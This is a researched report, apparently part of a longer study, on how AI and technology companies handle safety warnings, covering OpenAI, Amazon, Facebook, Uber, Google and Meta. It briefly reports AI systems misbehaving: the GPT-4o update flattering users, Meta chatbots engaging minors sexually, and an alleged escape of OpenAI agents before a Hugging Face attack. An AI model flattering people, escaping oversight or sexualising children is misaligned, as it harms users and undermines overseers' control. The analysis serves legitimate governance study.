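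The manager in the example cares only about money and effort. A manager who also worried about accidents might keep doing the safety work even if it paid less than the bonus, and many people at AI companies do care about safety. But the problem can arise without a bonus. If managers earn promotions by launching products, each hour they spend on safety slightly reduces their chances of promotion.

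Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work into separate jobs, with strong rewards for the employee whose results are easy to measure and weaker ones for the other. A safety team on fixed salaries fits this advice, but it solves the problem only if the team can do the work alone. The team usually needs product engineers to change the model, and those engineers still have growth targets.

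### Targets, staffing and time

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies. Their employers judged teams by "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or monthly users. One interviewee who had worked in trust and safety said that "quarterly goals will get in the way" however much people want to do a good job.

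An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that slowing the product down would save more money than it cost, and he never saw evidence that strong. The company didn't require such proof for growth, because it could watch growth on a chart.

Some staff responded by trying to develop metrics for fairness or ethics. When one interviewee recommended fairness toolkits to engineers, they asked him whether the passing mark was 80% or 85%. A metric would help with the part of the problem it measures, but it would give engineers no particular reason to think about the rest.

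Most of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that responsible AI work has low priority, and many describe severely understaffed teams that particularly lack designers and policy specialists. Managers often assign new hires to build products and models instead, and software engineers have little time left for fairness tests. The product team usually sets the timetable, so people checking a system for bias may have time for only a superficial check. Some of their colleagues avoid responsible AI work and choose projects with more resources.

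Start-ups find it even harder than large companies to act on governance concerns. Their staff may know that a bias test is worthwhile, but a company struggling to survive has little time for one and usually no specialists to run it. Frontier developers have the money of a large company and often the pace of a start-up, so it is unclear which group they resemble. Deng and colleagues list them among the companies that researchers most need to study.

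The review also found progress. In studies before 2023, many practitioners had never tested a system for fairness, and some developers discovered biases "by happenstance". Later studies more often describe regular tests, specialised jobs and internal databases of failures reported by users. One researcher who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 reported a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

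Some companies now include good documentation in employees' performance targets, which has encouraged people to keep doing this laborious work. The theory would predict this, because documents are much easier to count than prevented accidents. Other studies in the review describe documentation turning into box-ticking.

This evidence has several weaknesses. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies, and controlled experiments were very rare. People who work on responsible AI tend to think it deserves more money, as people in most departments do about their own work, and an interview can't show whether they are right. Participants came mostly from Western countries, especially the United States, although Deng and colleagues give conflicting figures for the American share. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning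 rather than generative AI. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, so they know the industry well but aren't independent of it.

### The personal cost of objecting

People rarely opposed the responsible AI staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed. Product teams were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help, until a recommendation threatened a launch date. A former engineer said no vice-president would speak up for a team that got in the way of someone else's launch. Without formal authority, the staff had to rely on persuasion. One woman avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product.

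Persuasion depends on personal relationships, which frequent reorganisations kept breaking up. One intern had three bosses in three months. Many managers may also never have met anyone from a responsible AI team. Ali and colleagues separately asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether their employer had such a team. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of one at their company.

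An interviewee who had worked at a large technology company said that "putting more brakes on it was a risky thing to do" if you were loud about it. Another interviewee had started his company's AI ethics work and then left. He had expected to have to tell a team one day to abandon a product just before launch, but he lacked the seniority to make that decision and had no protection if people blamed him for it. Many interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. They mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines.

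An employee who raises a concern bears the risk personally, while the benefit of a good warning goes to the company or the public. Suppose an employee would forfeit $2 million in shares if dismissed, and thinks that objecting loudly raises the chance of dismissal by 2 percentage points. Objecting then costs them $40,000 on average. Even if it prevents an accident that would have cost the company $25 million, they are unlikely to get a bonus, because nobody can see the accident they prevented.

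Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused to take part because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The sample may therefore exclude some of the people with the most to lose and overrepresent frustrated people, who were glad to talk.

### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has repeatedly created safety teams and then closed them. In July 2023 it created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. People familiar with the team later said OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

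OpenAI promised its safety researchers 20% of the computing power it had in 2023, not 20% of whatever it had later, so the promise was smaller than it sounded even if OpenAI kept it. If the company's computing power later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. Outsiders can't check how much safety researchers received unless OpenAI publishes how it divides its computing power.

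The Next Web is the source for the first three closures below. The source for the fourth is the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage.

| Team | Closed | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
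| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | After 16 months, its leader became "chief futurist" |
| Preparedness, which monitored catastrophic risks | August 2026 | Other groups took over its duties |

Several people who left OpenAI have criticised its priorities. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Brundage complained of increasingly tight limits on what he could publish, according to Fortune (2024), and argued that AI companies don't give safety the attention it deserves by default. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research on the risks of advanced AI was fit to publish. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that a researcher resigned in early 2026 over plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared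 could be used to manipulate users.

A company can close a safety team without cutting its work. Safety researchers who join the group that builds a model may learn about problems earlier and have more influence over the design. But if their new managers judge them by launches and test scores, safety again has to compete with work that is easier to measure. Outsiders could judge a merger better if they knew whether as many people worked on safety afterwards and whether any of them could delay a launch.

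Business needs may also influence which dangers researchers study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers published by five large AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release and paid less attention to problems such as bias in products already in use. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses.

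Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies avoid research that could make their products look bad or help people sue them. That is plausible, but the figure for universities, which have no chatbots of their own to protect, was only 6%. This may be partly because academics can't get data on how people use the products. Alignment research is also valuable in its own right. Published papers are an imperfect measure of what a company studies, since it can keep awkward findings to itself.

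### Three dismissals in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety employees. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack independently. The third employee, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

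OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of mishandling sensitive information. It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including clear violations of its policies, but gave no details. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The three researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He says that communicating with METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and its IT staff never completed her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter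 says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three also deny leaking to The Information concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can find real breaches of its rules and still punish them more harshly when the employee has caused it trouble. OpenAI hasn't published how it treated similar breaches by people who had never raised safety concerns, which would be the best evidence. Earlier in the year, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed plans for erotica in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false", so that case is equally hard to judge from outside.

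Clear rules could prevent some of these disputes. If an employee's job is to talk to an outside investigator, the company can agree in writing beforehand what the employee may share and who decides in doubtful cases. Without such an agreement, cautious employees will tell the investigator less than they could. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify giving METR less access.

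### The power to stop a launch

A company can also keep bonuses from drawing effort away from hard-to-measure work by making that work mandatory. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that restrictions can replace rewards when an employer can't easily judge performance. If a launch needs a safety reviewer's approval, the product manager in the invented example has to spend 10 hours a week on safety, however large the growth bonus is.

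A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies with a rule like this. Each product began with a mandatory impact assessment, and a committee had to approve any "sensitive use". The interviewees mostly liked the system. Several also said that product teams resented advice much less when it came early, while the design was still easy to change.

Such powers still seem to be unusual. Deng and colleagues report that review boards are fairly rare and often lack clear authority or money. Reviewers also need protection from the people whose launches they delay, because they are unlikely to use a veto if they expect to lose their jobs for it. But they have a reason to block too much if the company blames them for accidents and never for useful products that arrive late.

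A direct line to the board helps because it lets employees raise a warning without going through executives whose own success depends on the launch. But directors mostly work part-time and may need independent experts to tell them whether the employee is right. It is also hard to stay anonymous in a small team, since a complaint about a test that only four people ran probably came from one of them.

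### Whistleblower laws

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. The next month, current and former employees of frontier developers published an open letter asking for "a right to warn" about advanced AI, which VentureBeat printed in full. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal.

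California's S.B. 53 partly addresses this complaint. It forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and brief directors and officers every quarter.

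If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That would make it harder for a company to use a minor policy breach as an excuse. However, the protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on more general laws.

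The danger must also be catastrophic, which means roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A warning that a model flatters users, as GPT-4o did, would probably not qualify. S.B. 53 also does not protect reports to outside evaluators, so someone in Korbak's position could not safely assume that it covered conversations with METR.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, was broader. It covered contractors as well as employees. They could report security flaws that might let foreign actors steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Employees could win reinstatement and double back pay, and a company could not make them sign these rights away.

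These laws reduce the risk of speaking up without removing it. A lawsuit can take years, and a researcher who wins one may still find that other developers are reluctant to hire them. The laws also don't give anyone the power to fix the problem. A company could listen to an employee, send the monthly updates and still release the model unchanged, all while complying fully.

### Winning budgets with future laws

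According to Deng and colleagues, responsible AI staff who cite regulation to get money from executives present their work as a condition of selling in a regulated market, not as an optional ethical exercise. The argument works best at companies with established legal departments, where executives are used to paying to avoid legal trouble.

The example of privacy suggests that laws can make a difference. Privacy came first in all four surveys in the review that asked practitioners to rank responsible AI concerns, while the rankings of fairness and transparency varied. It is also the concern with the strongest laws, notably the European Union's data protection regulation. Several people interviewed by Ali and colleagues contrasted their own informal work with their companies' formal checks for privacy and security. Customers may also care more about privacy than about fairness, so the law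 is probably only part of the reason.

Lawsuits can have a similar effect. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's internal culture and alleges that, weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. These are only allegations, but if a court accepts that a company's culture can make it liable, safety staff at other companies will have a strong argument for larger budgets.

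Staff who win a budget by predicting a law could lose it if the law never passes. When the European Commission withdrew its AI Liability Directive, anyone who had used the directive to justify hiring lost part of their case. Even if a law passes, the budget may go mostly to paperwork. Some studies of finance, healthcare and recruitment, where laws already restrict discrimination, found that companies formally required fairness tests but rarely provided people with the skills to run them. Because a company can fill in a form without changing its product, Deng and colleagues want regulators to encourage or require companies to have trained staff, internal reviews and clear routes for raising concerns.

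## Warnings about facial analysis, recommendation and driving systems

Outsiders who can test a product can see whether a company has improved it or only completed paperwork. Researchers tested facial analysis software in 2017 and again in 2018, so it is possible to measure how companies responded to a warning. The evidence on Facebook's news feed and Uber's self-driving cars comes mostly from leaked documents and an accident investigation, and is harder to interpret.

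### The Gender Shades audit

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, warned that commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photo made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with anyone else. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. Gebru worked at Microsoft at the time.

Existing collections of test photos consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so a product could score well overall while failing badly for darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new collection from the official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers compared results for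 darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

IBM's gender classification software was wrong for 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. Random guessing would be wrong half the time. Poor photos might have explained the difference, so Buolamwini and Gebru analyzed the South African photos separately, because these had consistent lighting and poses. In that group, Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

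The researchers sent their results to the three companies on December 19, 2017, without identifying any company, and named the companies publicly in February 2018. The fix, training on more varied photos, was fairly cheap, and better accuracy made the products more attractive to customers. IBM released a new version of its product 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

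*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, adding Amazon and a small company called Kairos to the companies tested.

| Company | In the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2017 | The same, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
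| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

IBM responded fastest but still had by far the most errors of the three, so a quick response isn't always a good fix. IBM also created a new problem when it built a large, more varied collection of faces from Flickr photos of people who had never agreed to help train facial recognition.

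### What public naming can explain

Raji and Buolamwini think it helped that the audit named several competitors at once, since a company that did nothing would look worse as soon as another fixed its product. The results for Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, fit this explanation. Both could have read *Gender Shades* in February 2018 and tested their own software, and Kairos's founder wrote publicly about the problem. Six months later, both still made more errors on darker-skinned women than any company in the first audit.

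However, Microsoft, IBM and Face++ also received measurements of their own products and almost two months' private notice. Amazon's engineers might have fixed a 31% error rate just as quickly if told about it privately. To separate the effect of publicity from that of information, researchers would have to name some companies publicly and give others the same results in private.

Nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017, so their software may also have been improving. The companies weren't a random sample either. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded to the first audit.

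The companies' better test results may also overstate how much their products improved. The researchers kept the photos private between the two audits but described in the paper how to assemble a similar set, so a company could have tuned its software to do well on parliamentary portraits. Guessing gender is also a different task from matching a face to a name, which can get somebody arrested. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms. When the algorithms compared two photos, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

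Microsoft and IBM later withdrew the products they had improved. IBM left the facial recognition market in June 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop offering software that guesses people's gender.

### Amazon's dispute with the auditors

Amazon received warnings that its facial recognition software, Rekognition, made more mistakes with darker-skinned people and that police shouldn't be using it at all. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed that Amazon was secretly selling Rekognition to police, according to a statement the group made in 2020. In July 2018 the ACLU used the software to compare the 535 members of Congress with a collection of arrest photos, and it wrongly matched 28 members, Gizmodo reported. Nearly 40% of those 28 were people of colour, who made up about a fifth of Congress.

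Ending sales to police would have cost Amazon very little at first. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that one of its best-known police customers, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was paying about $7 a month. Amazon stood to lose more from giving up future government contracts. In May 2019, a shareholder proposal to halt sales to governments won only 2.4% of the vote.

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), answered Raji and Buolamwini in January 2019. AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* calls their work "misleading" and makes several objections:

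- The audit tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, while police use facial recognition, which matches faces.
- The researchers used an old version, which AWS had improved in November 2018.
- They didn't report a confidence threshold, the level of certainty below which a user ignores the software's answer. AWS recommended 99% for police.
- In AWS's own test on 12,000 photos, accuracy at guessing gender didn't differ significantly between six ethnic groups.

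Facial analysis and facial recognition are different tasks, so the audit can't show how often Rekognition would match the wrong suspect. But NIST's results make it hard to assume that matching didn't have the same problem. AWS wrote that it wanted to work with NIST but that nobody could download Rekognition to test it outside Amazon's systems.

The objection that the researchers tested an old version is weaker, because that version was the one Amazon was selling in August 2018. If the November version did fix the problem, Amazon acted within a year of *Gender Shades* even though the paper hadn't named it, which would count against the idea that companies need public shaming to act. AWS's test can't settle whether the problem was fixed, because it sorted people by ethnicity. Buolamwini and Gebru had chosen skin type because skin colour varies so much within an ethnic group.

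Confidence thresholds can greatly affect the results. After its update, IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the auditors found 17%. The figures differed because IBM counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. A high threshold is sensible for police work, but it protects people only if the police use it, and Amazon's software let customers choose a lower one.

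### The halt to police sales

On June 10, 2020, just over two years after the ACLU's first disclosure, Amazon stopped police use of Rekognition for a year. In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon said it hoped this would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. Pisani (2020) notes in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* that the company didn't explain why it was acting then. Protests over the police killing of George Floyd were spreading across the country, and IBM had left the market two days earlier.

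This is unusually good evidence that incentives mattered. No major new study of Rekognition's errors appeared that week, so Amazon knew about as much about its software as it had in May. But selling to police had become more damaging to its reputation, and perhaps a new law had become more likely. IBM's exit also meant that Amazon would lose less business to a competitor if it stopped. Executives could have changed their minds about policing for moral reasons, as many people did that month, but that would also have had little to do with new information about the software.

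Amazon extended the halt in May 2021 without giving a reason or an end date, according to WHDH's *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition*. Whether it has kept its promise is disputed. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reports that a former employee, Charles Forrest, accused the company in a British lawsuit of selling Rekognition to UK police. Amazon denies this.

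The halt also applied only to police. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that Israel's military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in 2024 for facial recognition and analysis, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*.

Congress never passed the rules that Amazon said it was waiting for. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that lawmakers reintroduced a bill in September 2026 to stop federal agencies from acquiring facial recognition systems. Earlier that year, the ACLU had filed two lawsuits over wrongful arrests that followed incorrect matches. One company's promise can't prevent such arrests if police can buy similar software from another.

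### Facebook's news feed

In January 2018 Facebook changed its news feed, the ranked list of posts that each user sees, to favour posts that would get people talking to each other. Its formula gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and up to 30 for a substantial comment. Angry posts attract a lot of comments and reactions, so they ranked high.

In 2017 a Facebook employee warned colleagues that favouring controversial posts, including those that made people angry, could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. The company's researchers later wrote that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts. In 2019 European political parties told the company that they were publishing more negative messages because these now spread further. The public learned most of this in the autumn of 2021, when newspapers published internal documents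 that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving.

The obvious fixes risked reducing engagement, meaning how much people click, comment and share. In spring 2020 Facebook stopped giving an extra boost to posts about politics and health that its software predicted people would reshare widely. Staff proposed doing the same for other subjects. According to an employee's notes of a meeting that April, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but didn't want to launch it if there was a "material tradeoff" with the company's engagement measure.

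Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020, about three years after the employee's warning. The Washington Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. This fix, at least, did not cause the loss of engagement that had made the company hesitate, and a test lasting a few weeks could have shown that years earlier.

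Fixes to resharing would probably have reduced engagement more. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, working with Meta, removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. Their 2023 paper in *Science* reports that these users saw less content from untrustworthy sources but also clicked and reacted less, which suggests that Zuckerberg had reason to expect a trade-off. The change had no detectable effect on the users' political attitudes. Three months may be too short for that, and changing some users' feeds can't show what happens when every politician adapts to the formula. But the result makes it easier to believe that some people at Facebook honestly doubted how much harm the formula did.

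Zuckerberg said the disclosures gave a false picture of the company. In 2021 Facebook began showing less political content and giving less weight to predicted comments and shares when it ranked political posts. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would recommend more political content again, reversing part of the 2021 change.

### Uber's test cars

On March 13, 2018, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving unit, warned executives and lawyers in an email that its test cars were "routinely in accidents". He wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and that some of the operators, who sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, seemed poorly vetted or trained. Miller wanted a second person back in every car, a much smaller fleet, and a rule letting any employee ground it. The Information published the email that December.

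A second operator would have roughly doubled the staff needed for each car, and a smaller fleet would have collected less data. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months before. The unit was also in a hurry. The New York Times reported that the unit was preparing to demonstrate the cars to Uber's new chief executive in April and hoped to carry paying passengers without a human driver by the end of the year.

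Five days after the email, one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but didn't identify her as a pedestrian, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the car's designers hadn't provided for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software recognised a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to brake safely. The car's factory-fitted automatic braking was off, and the operator was watching a television show on her phone.

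The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the unit had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. It blamed all three failings on an "inadequate safety culture". It also criticised Arizona for weak oversight of the tests.

Uber suspended its tests on public roads right after the crash. When it resumed them in Pittsburgh that December, it put two people in each car, as Miller had asked nine months earlier. But by then Uber was clearly responding to a death. The crash came five days after Miller's email, which is too soon to judge what Uber would have done about the email alone.

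Uber's earlier record is more useful, though also ambiguous. Investigators counted 37 crashes involving its test cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In most, another vehicle hit Uber's car. Executives could have taken this as a sign that human drivers were the problem.

Uber sold the unit to a competitor, Aurora, in December 2020. The European Transport Safety Council's *"Inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019) reports that the NTSB wanted a federal review before companies could test such cars on public roads. In 2021 the national road safety regulator instead began requiring companies to report crashes, which gives officials information only after a crash has happened.

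### Why some fixes came sooner

| Change | Likely cost to the company | Who could see the harm | Outside pressure beforehand | Time from warning to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, IBM and Face++ improve gender guesses | Low, and the product got better | Anyone with suitable photos | A public audit and press coverage | 2 to 6 months |
| Amazon halts police sales | Little current revenue, perhaps large future contracts | Mainly police and people they wrongly suspected | Two years of campaigning, then mass protests | About 25 months |
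| Facebook stops rewarding angry reactions | Feared loss of engagement | Mostly its own researchers | Much general criticism, little about the formula | About 3 years |
| Uber puts a second operator back | Wages and slower testing | Mostly staff, until someone died | Little until the crash | 9 months |

The quickest changes were cheap and outsiders could check them, as the incentive explanation predicts, but they were also the easiest to understand. An engineer who learns that facial analysis software fails on darker-skinned women knows roughly what to do, but may not know how to fix a news feed that makes politics angrier. There are few cases, and cost, visibility and pressure tended to change together, so nobody can say how much each one mattered.

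Uber doesn't fit this pattern well, because a fatal crash was bound to be highly visible and bad for the company, yet it tested its cars with only one operator in each. Like OpenAI with its security, Uber seems to have given too little weight to a possible disaster that would also hurt itself.

Twitter's response to complaints about its photo-cropping software is a more encouraging case. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts how users noticed in 2020 that the software often kept white faces in the picture and cut out Black ones. Anyone could check this by posting two portraits in one image, and thousands of people did. Twitter ran its own tests and published the results. It had almost nothing to lose by showing the whole photo, and it largely stopped cropping photos automatically in the spring of 2021, about eight months after the complaints spread.

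### The warnings nobody hears about

These cases are a poor guide to how often companies ignore warnings. Haugen copied documents because she thought Facebook was doing harm, and Miller's email became news because Herzberg died. If Uber had put a second operator in every car on March 14, 2018, and Herzberg had crossed the road safely, hardly anyone outside the company would have heard of Miller or his warning.

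An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reasonable warnings, acts promptly on 900 and neglects 100. Leaks and lawsuits reveal a fifth of the neglected warnings, but only 1% of the others become public. Outsiders then learn of 20 failures and 9 successes, and conclude that the company neglects about 69% of warnings rather than 10%. If it neglected half of all warnings, outsiders would see 100 failures and 5 successes and put the figure at about 95%, so a careful company and a careless one would both appear to neglect most warnings.

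The bias could also run in the other direction, because companies like to publicise their fixes and neglected warnings about hard-to-trace harms may never come to light. Case studies are useful for learning how a warning fails, as with the notes of Zuckerberg's meeting, but they can't establish how often this happens.

To measure how often companies act on warnings, researchers have to pick the warnings before they know how the companies will respond. Raji and Buolamwini came close, because they retested every company from the first audit, whether or not it had acted. Computer security has much larger records of this kind. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, reports each flaw privately to the software's maker and normally publishes the details after 90 days if the maker hasn't fixed it. Of the 376 flaws it reported under this deadline from 2019 to 2021, makers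 had fixed 351, or 93%, by the time it published its figures in early 2022.

The same method could be applied to AI companies' handling of governance concerns, though that percentage wouldn't apply, because software makers usually agree on what counts as a flaw and when they have fixed it, and they know that the details will come out. The monthly updates that S.B. 53 requires should soon give large developers dated records of what employees told them and what they did next. Publishing just the number of warnings, how many led to a change and how long each change took would let outsiders compare companies without waiting for a leak.

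## Warnings about chatbots and AI agents

Outsiders learn about warnings over chatbots and AI agents mostly from leaks, lawsuits and companies' own accounts of their mistakes. These sources overrepresent failures, as they do for Facebook and Uber. Still, a few of the records are detailed enough to establish who knew about a danger, when, and what the company would have given up by acting.

### A paper on large language models

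In 2020 Google's own researchers warned its managers about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Timnit Gebru, who led the company's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. They argued that developers were training models on more text than anyone could check for bias, that training used a lot of energy, and that readers would mistake fluent text for understanding. They wanted developers to document their data and weigh the risks before building larger models.

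Taking that advice would have slowed work that mattered to Google, which already used a language model in its search engine and was building bigger ones. In November 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru set conditions for staying, and in early December Google told her it accepted her resignation, though she says Google fired her.

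The length of the delay is hard to measure because the paper recommended a general change of course with no obvious end point. Dean's criticism may have been sincere, and researchers do disagree about which references a paper needs. But authors can add missing references in a few days, so the criticism doesn't explain why Google wanted its employees' names removed. The company's commercial interest in language models explains that better, although Google was more cautious with its own chatbots than this dispute suggests.

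### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a public warning about sycophancy before it released the GPT-4o update in April 2025. In October 2023 Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five AI assistants, including OpenAI's, and found that all five tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. People also sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. A company that trains a model on users' approval should therefore expect some flattery.

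OpenAI says that in training the update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, and that this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers then told the people deciding on the launch that the model felt slightly off.

Holding the update back would have cost OpenAI little in sales, because ChatGPT already worked and the company expected users to notice only a subtle change. But The New York Times reported that people who tried the new version were more likely to come back each day. OpenAI would have given up that increase in daily use, at least until it found out what was bothering the testers.

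Users complained over the first weekend. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and let some users volunteer to try new versions early.

OpenAI's delay was three days counting from the end of the rollout, or about 18 months counting from Sharma and colleagues' paper. Honest misjudgement explains part of the decision to launch, but not why OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. The company's published rules for its models had included a warning against flattering users since February 2025, but it measured users' approval far more closely than sycophancy.

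OpenAI's later decisions also suggest that growth mattered a lot. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who had become attached to the old model protested, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. That October, according to The New York Times, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

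Families sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. The company removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI had acted on the April 2025 update within three days, and the version it later removed was less flattering than that update. But anyone who considers GPT-4o itself too sycophantic could say that the company took ten months to act.

### Meta's rules on chatbots and minors

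In early 2024 Meta's child safety staff objected to plans for AI companions that could have romantic or sexual conversations, according to messages that New Mexico's attorney general later filed in a lawsuit against the company. Reuters reported on the messages in January 2026. Some staff wanted parents to be able to switch the chatbots off. An employee wrote that managers in the generative AI division had refused, saying the decision was Zuckerberg's. Meta accuses the state of cherry-picking documents, and according to other messages, Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers.

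The best-known evidence is Meta's internal rules on what its chatbots could say, a document of more than 200 pages for staff and contractors. Reuters revealed in August 2025 that the rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, though they forbade some sexual descriptions of children under 13. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, as had its chief ethicist.

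Meta could have changed the wording at almost no expense. It would have lost users by keeping teenagers away from the companions, and Zuckerberg had a competitive reason to avoid that. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that he had pushed staff to loosen the chatbots' restrictions because he felt Meta had missed out on the success of Snapchat and TikTok and didn't want that to happen again. The newspaper's tests also found that the chatbots would have sexual conversations with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests manufactured, but it stopped such accounts from using its main chatbot for sexual role-play.

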